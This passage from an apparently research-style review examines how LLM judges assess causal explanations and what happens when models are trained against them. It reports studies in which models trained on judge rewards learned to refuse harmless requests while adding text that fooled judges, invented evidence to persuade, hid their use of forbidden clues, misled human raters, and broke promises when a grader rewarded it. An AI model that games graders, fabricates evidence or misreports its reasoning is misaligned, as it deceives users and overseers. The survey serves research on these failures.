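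The 120 stories came from a pool with no uncertain verdicts, and the researchers used 14 uncertain cases only for extra analysis. Agreement on a random sample of all the stories would therefore probably be lower. The human labels may also miss some contradictions, although these annotators had the same detailed criteria as the judges.

The study did not compare this procedure with a plain request to find contradictions in the same stories, so the gain from citing both facts is unknown. FlawedFictions also required judges to locate both halves of a contradiction, and its judges did badly on longer stories. Newer models, three judges instead of one, and the step-by-step check could each explain some of the difference in results.

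Requiring the judge to cite evidence also lets others check its findings. A program can confirm that both quoted passages are in the text, and a person can compare two sentences in seconds without reading the whole answer. This makes false alarms much easier to find, but it doesn't reveal contradictions that the judge missed.

In the stories, 56 percent of the first contradictions for the six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came after the tenth step. A test that stopped there would have made these models look more consistent than they are.

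A model that finds a conflict may not reflect it in its final verdict. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tests 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of engineering problems, one consistent and one with a planted flaw. According to its full title, models can still report the impossible problem as solved. As with exaggeration in the cancer-trial experiment, a test of detection alone can't confirm that a contradiction will lower a judge's score.

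### Contradictions about causes

Most of this evidence comes from fiction, where contradictions tend to be about names, places, dates and possessions. The judges classified the first contradiction in each of 971 flawed interactive stories. A category counted only if at least two of the judges who had found a contradiction chose it.

| Kind of conflict | Stories |
|---|---|
| Time | 275 |
| Facts about the world | 140 |
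| A character's condition | 108 |
| Identity | 65 |
| Relationships | 40 |
| What a character knows | 6 |
| Causes | 0 |
| Other | 3 |
| No agreement on the kind | 334 |

Two judges never agreed that a story's first contradiction was about causes, but the stories' causal claims may still have been inconsistent. A conflict about causes often involves some other kind of fact too, so a judge could reasonably class the example of the March rise and the May introduction as a conflict about time, and the one about random allocation as a conflict about facts. The criteria also required a strict contradiction, so an implausible cause didn't count. In a third of the flawed stories, the judges didn't agree on any category.

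ConStory-Bench's timeline and plot category includes "causal logic violations", such as an effect out of proportion to its cause, and "causeless effects", meaning major events, skills or resources that appear without any preparation. The checker found 60 percent of the planted errors in the whole category, but Li, Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the causal ones it found.

An effect with no stated cause is also a different problem from a contradiction. If a chatbot wrote that ticket counts jumped in June and never gave a reason, no two sentences would conflict, so even a perfect comparison of every pair would find nothing. A judge would have to recognize that the explanation needed a cause and then search the whole text to confirm that none was given. Judges did poorly at a similar task in mathematics, where they gave generous ratings to solutions with many of the middle steps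 removed.

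## What happens to explanations when a model is trained against such a judge?

A judge that sometimes overrates a fluent but invalid explanation does little harm when it grades one answer. Selection and training apply the same judge to thousands of answers, so its errors can add up in one direction. Whether explanations become less valid depends on how the qualities the judge rewards relate to validity among the model's answers.

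### Keeping the most fluent of 16 answers

Suppose the chatbot writes 16 answers to the manager's question, and a judge that scores only fluency picks the best. Measure fluency and causal validity in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line. The most fluent of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in fluency. If ρ is the correlation between fluency and validity, the average validity of the chosen answer is

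$$E(\text{validity of the chosen answer}) = 1.77\,\rho$$

If the two are unrelated, the manager gets a better-written answer that is no more or less likely to be valid. If the correlation is −0.3, validity falls by about 0.53 standard deviations. If half of all the answers are valid, about 29 percent of the chosen ones would be valid at that correlation, compared with about 71 percent at a correlation of 0.3. Choosing from more answers makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. At −0.3, the loss is 0.31 standard deviations with 4 answers and 0.75 with 100.

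The correlation could be positive, because a model that knows a subject can probably write about it more clearly. It could also be negative, because the right answer to the manager's question is a cautious one and several reward models penalise hedging. It may well be positive for questions with strong evidence and negative for questions with weak evidence.

To find out, researchers would need to have one model answer many causal questions, many times each. Experts would mark whether the evidence supports each causal claim, preferably after someone had restated the claims in uniform wording so that fluent writing didn't sway the experts. The researchers would then correlate these marks with the judge's scores separately for each question.

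The separate calculation matters because a judge chooses among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have. The toy model predicts 27 percent from the 0.27 correlation. Part of the shortfall probably comes from ties, since the judge gave equal scores in about two thirds of the comparisons.

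The two correlations could have opposite signs. If easy questions get answers that are both fluent and valid, the overall correlation may be positive even though the more fluent answers to any one question are less valid. Question difficulty would then be a confounder, like seniority in the support-staff example. Landesberg's reference scores measure general quality, so they don't establish the sign for causal validity.

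### Selecting and training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this kind of selection on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it scored most persuasive. With open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and added about one checkable factual claim per conversation. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

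The gain was much smaller for commercial models, at 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose from. Selecting for validity would also change little when the replies are alike.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the direction of the effect. The study uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. One language model acts as the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another acts as a juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The task resembles causal explanation because a prosecutor has to explain how the defendant's actions produced the evidence.

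Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 of these exchanges, adjusting for the case, the instructions and the model that played the prosecutor. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction. Some honest strategies, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with conviction. They did not adjust for other differences, such as the length of the arguments, so the invented evidence may not have caused the juror to change its mind.

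The prosecutor was then trained with the rise in the juror's probability as its main reward. Against a juror who started at 10 percent, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Invented claims also became more common in two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

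The researchers used the same model, with different instructions, as the juror and as the detector of invented claims. So a model may still reward a fabrication that it can identify when asked. Similarly, the models in the cancer-trial experiment recognised exaggeration but were still influenced by it.

After the prosecutor learned to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, it still used dishonest or coercive strategies about as often as before. Subtracting reward for each such strategy cut their use by more than half. This penalty reduced pressure more than distortion, and it made the prosecutor less persuasive.

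This strongly demonstrates that rewarding persuasion can produce false evidence. The result applies only partly to ordinary reward models, which score an answer's quality and don't directly reward changing someone's mind. But Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations make many judges reject fewer wrong answers. Training a model against such a judge therefore creates a similar incentive.

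### When the trained model fools a better judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used general requests whose answers no program could check. The researchers treated a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. For the judges that reasoned, the researchers first trained them to imitate the large judge's written reasoning, then trained them with a reward for coming close to its scores.

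Each small judge supplied the reward for training other language models for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests. In the table, agreement is 100 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold standard | Did the gold standard also end up giving high scores? |
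|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The trained models eventually received nearly top marks from almost any judge that trained them. When the judge didn't reason, the gold standard's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. In terms of the toy model, the correlation between the judge's score and quality changed during training. It was positive among the trained model's early answers, but training led to new kinds of answers that the small judge overrated.

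This was hard to predict from the agreement figures. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only training against the smaller judge produced models that the gold standard rated highly.

Even that success was false. One of the models trained with a reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as a good answer. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers, and all of them used this trick. The gold-standard judge kept accepting these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1 was also fooled on a separate public benchmark, where it preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time.

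The experiment shows that training can find weaknesses that several judges share, including judges much larger than the one supplying the reward. It did not test explanations. A person would immediately notice a refusal to write an essay, but an invalid causal explanation would be harder to notice, so reading a sample of answers might not reveal the problem.

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rubric-based rewards. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges of the same quality without rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. For the support-staff question, a rubric that gave points for describing a mechanism but not for addressing who received the assistant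 would reward the story about faster typing.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to monitor such training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the researchers count the criteria that only the training judge accepts. A growing gap between the judges is a useful warning, but its absence is weak reassurance, because in the experiment by Liu and colleagues the stronger judge was fooled too.

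### Explanations that hide how the model decided

An explanation can also misstate how the chatbot reached its answer. The chatbot might write that it compared staff of the same rank when it had only subtracted 24 from 36. An ordinary reward model has no access to the chatbot's actual reasoning, so it can't detect the false account.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model solves algebra problems with the solution in its prompt and is told not to use it. In the other, the model chooses "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone in a named profession and is told not to rely on stereotypes. The reward models gave high scores to correct algebra answers that didn't mention the solution, and lower scores to those that mentioned using it. A model could therefore gain reward by using the solution and hiding that it had.

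The researchers first had a reward model pick the best of 16 answers. In the algebra task, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 93.3 percent, while the share of answers that admitted using the solution fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent. Selection also raised accuracy when the solution was missing from the prompt, so these figures alone would exaggerate the problem. The advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. Naming the profession increased the share of stereotypical answers by 7.9 points before selection and 23.1 points after it, and admissions did not rise as much.

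Next, they trained the model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored of ten answers. They counted an explanation as misleading if the model gave the right or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden clue was in the prompt, and didn't admit using it. To give the reward model the missing information, they repeated each question without the clue. If the answer was right or stereotypical only with the clue, they added a sentence to it saying that the model had used the clue. The table gives results for the larger of two reward models, based on the majority of 16 answers to each question.

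| | Misleading, algebra | Misleading, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Trained with ordinary scores | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Trained with scores that reflected the added sentence | 34.3% | 15.2% |

Adding a sentence that told the reward model what had influenced the answer undid most of the harm in the pronoun task but less than half of it in algebra. Across both reward models and both rules for adding the sentence, misleading explanations became less common in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in algebra, when the larger reward model did the scoring and the trained model gave only its most likely answer.

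The method works only if someone already suspects a particular clue and can remove it. An answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the clue, so some explanations counted as misleading may be accurate. The study concerns what caused the model's answer, not what causes events in the world. Even if the chatbot honestly explained how it subtracted two averages, the manager would still be left with an invalid conclusion about the assistant.

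### Arguments that people find harder to fault

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related effect on human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used reward models for the reading task, and for programming they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

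| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But the models' arguments in the reading task were generally unconvincing, because the reward depended only on the answer.

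In one example from before training, a model began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the reader noticed. The examples suggest that after training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used evidence that was better chosen or more convincingly invented. This is a particular concern for judges that look for contradictions, because training may remove the contradictions that would have revealed an error without correcting the error itself.

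Wen and colleagues also report "subtle causal fallacies" hidden in the trained models' answers. Their example is an argument that because certain academic journals let authors pay for open access, those journals must follow one publishing practice while other journals follow another. The conclusion doesn't follow, but the argument isn't about one event causing another, so the error is closer to the missing logical steps in mathematics than to a confounder. Wen and colleagues give examples of these changes but don't count them, and the models were small ones from 2023, so the study is better evidence that people accepted more wrong answers than of exactly why they did.

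### Learning what the grader rewards

A model could exploit a judge without learning any general concept of being graded, because training made high-scoring phrases more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also learn to act on information about what a grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

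The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although using it was the way to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
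|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In similar tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over training, so the later versions had probably not just become better at absorbing the documents.

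The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the study did not examine explanations. Still, the results suggest a further risk for causal claims. A model that had learned its grader prefers decisive answers might state a cause firmly when it expected that grader but express doubt when it expected an expert in causal inference. Tests of its causal caution would then be weak evidence of how it answers managers.

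### Direct measures of contradictions and causal errors

A limited search found no study that trained a model against a judge of ordinary prose and then counted unsupported causal claims or contradictions between distant passages in the model's writing. Three studies measured something similar.

*CLARity* (2025) found that contradictions between a model's reasoning and its final answer on multiple-choice legal questions became more common during reinforcement learning. In one frequent kind, the model called several options plausible in its reasoning but included only some of them in its answer. Wrong answers were inconsistent with their reasoning much more often than right ones, which supports treating a contradiction as a warning sign. The paper's remedy is to include consistency in the reward. But it is clear where to check for a contradiction between an argument and its conclusion, and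 less clear for one between two passages in the middle of a long answer.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* comes closest to answering this question for causal reasoning. It used a language model to look for errors in the derivations that models wrote before and after training on questions about causal graphs. But the reward was based on a computed correct answer, so the study doesn't show what happens when the reward comes from a judge that prefers plausible prose. Even a reliable reward for the answer may not improve the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that on tasks where models' written reasoning had little effect on their answers after training, training without written reasoning raised accuracy about as much as training with it.

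A judge can also make reasoning more valid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a judge with rubrics to reward the reasoning in mathematical solutions, and examined solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. "Miracle steps", which jump to the right answer without a valid derivation, fell from 175 to 50. Unverified assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167. Reasoning mistakes that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. The result for unverified assumptions matters most for causal explanations, because the claim about the 12 tickets also depends on one.

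## Does it help to ask the judge what would change the outcome?

Warning judges to be careful made them stricter, but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the support-staff answer, a developer could instead ask the judge what would happen to ticket counts if the company gave everyone the assistant, rather than whether the explanation is correct. The best test of this idea uses explanations of why a set of rules denied somebody's request, because a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse the decision.

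### A true reason that doesn't help

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets of more than $100,000 and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars it from admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B had the rules and the application, and explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, its home would still disqualify it.

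Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. Let x be the facts of the case, D the decision rule and Δ the facts that the explanation cites as reasons. Δ leaves out facts about what the person is asking for, since requesting a different grant doesn't solve the problem of getting this one. Then

$$\text{valid} \iff \text{some case } y \text{ has } D(y) = \text{allow and } y_f = x_f \text{ for every fact } f \notin \Delta$$

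In the housing case, Δ contains only the assets. The family still owns the home whatever value the assets take, so no such y exists and the explanation fails. An explanation that cited both facts would pass.

A "reason" is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial of this request, whatever the other facts are. The family's case has two reasons, the assets and the home. Arunkumar V adapts a known theorem to show that an explanation passes exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason, provided the request itself doesn't force a denial. If the explanation cites nothing from some reason, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, so the request is still denied. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can reverse the denial, the remaining facts guarantee it by themselves, so they contain a complete reason from which the explanation cites nothing.

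One true reason is enough if it is the only one, or if it shares a fact with each of the others. Suppose people may edit a report if they are editors, or if they wrote the report and it is still open. Someone who is not an editor and did not write the report, which is now closed, has two reasons for the denial:

- The person is not an editor and did not write the report.
- The person is not an editor and the report is closed.

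An explanation that gives either reason in full passes, because becoming an editor would solve the problem.

### Seven sets of rules

Arunkumar V turned seven real sets of rules into programs. Four of the sets control access to computer systems, two written for Cedar and two for Gatekeeper, which are tools for such rules. The other three determine who can get US food assistance, student aid and public housing. For each set, a program checked every possible combination of facts.

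| Rules | Denials with two or more reasons | Share of these in which no single reason is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, shared documents | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% |
| Cedar, GitHub permissions | 16 of 336 | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, approved software sources | 192 of 448 | 100% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged software | 56 of 276 | 100% |
| Food assistance | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% |
| Student aid | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% |
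| Public housing | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% |

The GitHub permissions are the exception because their reasons share a fact about the user's role. The counts give every combination of facts equal weight, so they don't show how often real applicants have several reasons against them.

Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program applied the criterion. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and 95 percent of those verdicts matched the automated ones.

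When a denial had several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave valid explanations 92 to 99 percent of the time, while the 11 smallest open models did so 23 to 70 percent of the time. The usual prompt asked for only two to four sentences for an audit log, so the models were only partly to blame for leaving reasons out. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the rate for the weakest model, Gemma-3-12B, from 23 to 84 percent. Asking models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference in the three small models that Arunkumar V tested.

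### Three questions for the same judge

Three judges each rated 2,800 of these explanations from 1 to 5. They saw the rules and the facts of the case, and answered three questions:

- Are the reasons true of this case?
- If the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, would the request succeed?
- How good is the explanation overall for the person?

The results use a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half:

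$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{valid}} > s_{\text{invalid}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{valid}} = s_{\text{invalid}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

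The correctness question did badly mainly because an explanation can state a true reason and still be useless to the applicant. Even a perfect answer about truth would therefore reveal little about usefulness. On denials with several reasons, a program that checked whether each explanation gave a reason from the system's own record of the decision did no better than guessing (0.49).

The outcome question worked very well for GPT-6 Luna and nearly as well for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rating of overall quality was a much better guide than the answer about the outcome. A developer without an exact answer key would have had trouble telling which judges' answers to the question to trust.

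The comparison with overall quality matters more for reward models than the comparison with correctness, because most reward models score quality. Luna also rated 700 of the explanations with only one question per prompt. Its AUROC for the outcome question was still 0.97, but its AUROC for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so answering the outcome question first had improved the quality rating. Luna would therefore misorder about 3 percent of pairs with the outcome question and 11 percent with the quality question alone. This gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between 0.62 and 0.97. A more general quality question might do worse, since this one mentioned the person whose request had failed.

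The criterion is also easy to meet. An explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would change the outcome, even a change it doesn't suggest, so it can always pass by citing every fact the person could change. When three small models generated advice on what to change, a program applied the advice as written. This changed the outcome for 17 to 21 percent of the explanations, although 25 to 34 percent had passed.

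Other work supports the finding that judges overlook missing reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 judges could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones when the decision itself was correct. In one example, a model rejects a claim for missing a deadline, but ignores a valid waiver of that deadline. The rejection is still correct because the policy doesn't cover the claim. The best judge had an AUROC of only 0.58, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.53. The study didn't test whether asking judges what would change the outcome would help.

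In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more general weakness. Judges that gave stable verdicts averaged 0.945 for ignoring harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to small edits that changed the quality under assessment. Such a judge could easily rate an explanation with one reason the same as an explanation with both.

### When nobody has written down the rules

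The judges in the denied-request study could answer the outcome question by changing a fact and applying the rules again. Having the rules matters a great deal, at least for models writing explanations. Without the text of the rules, the share of valid explanations from Gemma-4-31B fell from 97 to 58 percent, and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing.

There are no established rules for how a writing assistant affects support staff, so predicting what would happen if the company gave it to everyone requires knowing the effect in dispute. The question might still prompt the judge to consider who already uses the assistant, much as models regained their causal caution in business advice when asked to reconsider. But the judge might also reason that staff would type faster and conclude that everyone would close 12 more tickets.

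*LIBERTy* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such imagined outcomes. It tests explanations of language models' behaviour using texts from a known causal process, so a program can compute how each text would differ if one factor changed. Explanations based on versions written by language models did poorly, because the models edited the texts according to rough assumptions and not the actual process. These versions had looked good in an earlier benchmark because its reference texts came from people, who make similar minimal edits. So a judge's account of what would have happened could convince human readers and still be wrong.

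### Running the change instead of imagining it

Sometimes a developer can make the change and see what happens. This is often possible for failures of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed attempt and reruns all the later steps. It counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model judge whether a correct step would have led to success, using only the record of the attempt.

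Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the record can't separate a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanies it. They examined attacks that reached agents through material the agents read. Responses from online services carried 85 percent of the successful attacks, but that share isn't evidence that the route is especially dangerous, because 85 percent of the tasks used it. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route was more dangerous.

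Their second experiment shows that testing a change by running it also requires care. They saved a program's state at 24 points and restored each saved state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the points when tools rarely failed and at 20 when tools failed more often. This happened because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original.

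Pakhomov and Nijkamp make a good case for running the change where possible, but they did not measure how often a judge's imagined result matches the real one. To run the change for the manager's question, the company would have to assign the assistant at random in an experiment. Code run on the existing records could only compare staff of the same rank.

### Can models predict what a treatment will do?

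A judge might not need to know the exact mechanism if it could forecast the results of interventions well. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested this kind of forecasting with 878 comparisons from 655 medical trials. Claude Sonnet 5 read each trial's plan and predicted the difference in outcome between the treated and comparison groups, then repeated the prediction with the treatment hidden.

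With the treatment shown, its squared error was 43.0 percent of that of a simple baseline, which always predicted the average effect. With the treatment hidden, the figure was 53.8 percent. Koyun measures what the model gained from knowing the treatment as

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with treatment shown}}{\text{error with treatment hidden}} = 1 - \frac{0.430}{0.538} = 0.20$$

Chance variation in the trials would limit even a perfect forecaster to about 0.82. Most of the model's advantage over the baseline therefore came from information about the disease, the patients and the outcome measured. A judge could have the same weakness and rate an effect as plausible because improvements of that size are common in such trials.

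The score of 0.20 probably understates the model's knowledge of drugs, because the rest of a plan often reveals the treatment. A smaller Claude model guessed the hidden type of drug 45 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet 5 correctly reversed the direction of its prediction in 86 percent of cases. However, some of the results may have been in its training data. Sonnet 5 was also overconfident, since its 90 percent ranges contained the true result only 70 percent of the time.

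Results from economics are more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the effects of planned studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Many of the real effects were small, so the comparison with simple guesses is more informative:

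| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 75 to 83 percent of them.

This is strong evidence that a judge can know something about an intervention before anybody tries it. But nearly all the studies were randomised, and Vivalt chose ones with detailed plans. Forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, and a judge of a chatbot's reply may have only a few sentences to read.

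Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects in 70 US survey experiments, and were about as accurate as combined human forecasts. But the predictions consistently overestimated the size of the effects. A judge with this bias would be too willing to accept claims that exaggerate an effect.

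A judge could use such forecasts as a check. Before reading the chatbot's explanation, it could estimate how much a writing assistant is likely to raise ticket counts. An extra 12 tickets on top of 24 is a 50 percent increase, which might look too large by comparison. But the estimate couldn't show that the true effect was zero, and the check would also count against a surprising effect that was real.

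### The test that is still missing

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that asked judges both an outcome question and a correctness question about the same explanations in medicine, economics or a similar field. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It asks models whether the scientific literature supports each of 17 causal hypotheses, 11 of which are supported. This is a correctness question, but the study doesn't include an outcome question.

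Results from finished randomised trials could serve as the correct answers in a proper comparison. Researchers could write one explanation that states the effect a trial found and another that states a much larger effect, then ask some judges which explanation is correct and others what the treatment would do. The trials would have to be newer than the judges' training data.

Trials can't provide answers for explanations of single events. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that only one outcome is observable for a given person at a given time. For example, nobody can see how many tickets one employee would have closed on the same day without the assistant.

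The outcome question can also mislead when a cause has a backup. In one of Chang's test cases, a worker deals with a warehouse fire before the sprinklers come on, and the storage room is undamaged. If the sprinklers would have worked in time, the room would have been safe without the worker too. A judge that asked only whether removing the worker would change the outcome would wrongly conclude that the worker didn't prevent the damage. Similarly, the housing family's assets are a real reason for the denial, even though changing them alone wouldn't reverse it. The outcome question suits a manager deciding whether to give everyone the assistant, but a judge that relied on it alone would reject some true explanations of why something happened.

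## Can reward models be trained to check causal reasoning?

Besides changing the judge's question, a developer could retrain the judge on examples that require attention to causes. Researchers describe several training methods for reward models as causal, but these methods deal with what causes a high score, whereas the manager's problem is a causal claim in the answer.

### Teaching a scorer to ignore length and format

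In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph of how people choose between two answers. A preference can depend on how well each answer meets the prompt and on artifacts, which are features such as length or bold type that have nothing to do with the prompt. Ordinary preference data may not show which of these matters, because the better answers are often longer.

Their solution is to borrow answers from other prompts. Each prompt has two answers of its own, and the method adds four that were written for two other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs:

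- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers competes with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer wins.
- In six pairs, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

A long answer that won under its own prompt now loses under a different one, so length predicts the winner less well. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent, but accuracy on its reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Under the new labels, an answer wins by being on topic, whether or not it is valid, so the chatbot's claim about the 12 tickets would win all four of its new pairs.

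Srivastava and colleagues went further with CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling). Their graph assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and on attributes such as accuracy and relevance. They create new training pairs in four steps:

1. A large language model lists the attributes that matter for a question.
2. The model rewrites answers to make a good one worse, or a bad one better, on a single attribute. The better version is labelled the winner.
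3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If Δ is the difference between two scores and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that difference, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

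The penalty for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score. It rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by two points.

The table compares three reward models with the same base model and the same original preference data. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| The same kind of questions, reworded or padded | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
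| Right answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

This is good evidence that CROME reduces the preference for long answers. The mathematics result suggests that a scorer can become much less sensitive to style without getting better at checking reasoning.

One of the paper's examples asks for two potential causes of global warming. The "more accurate" version of the answer adds that greenhouse gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation. A reward model could learn from this pair to prefer answers that describe a mechanism. It could not learn to tell a true mechanism from a false one, because neither answer contains a false one. Such training might therefore also raise the score of the story about faster typing.

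Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct a process reward model for mathematics after training. In their example, the model gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They look for internal features that are more active in overrated wrong steps than in normal ones. They then average the score a step would get with such a feature present (z = 1) and absent (z = 0):

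$$\text{adjusted score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(x, z{=}1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(x, z{=}0)$$

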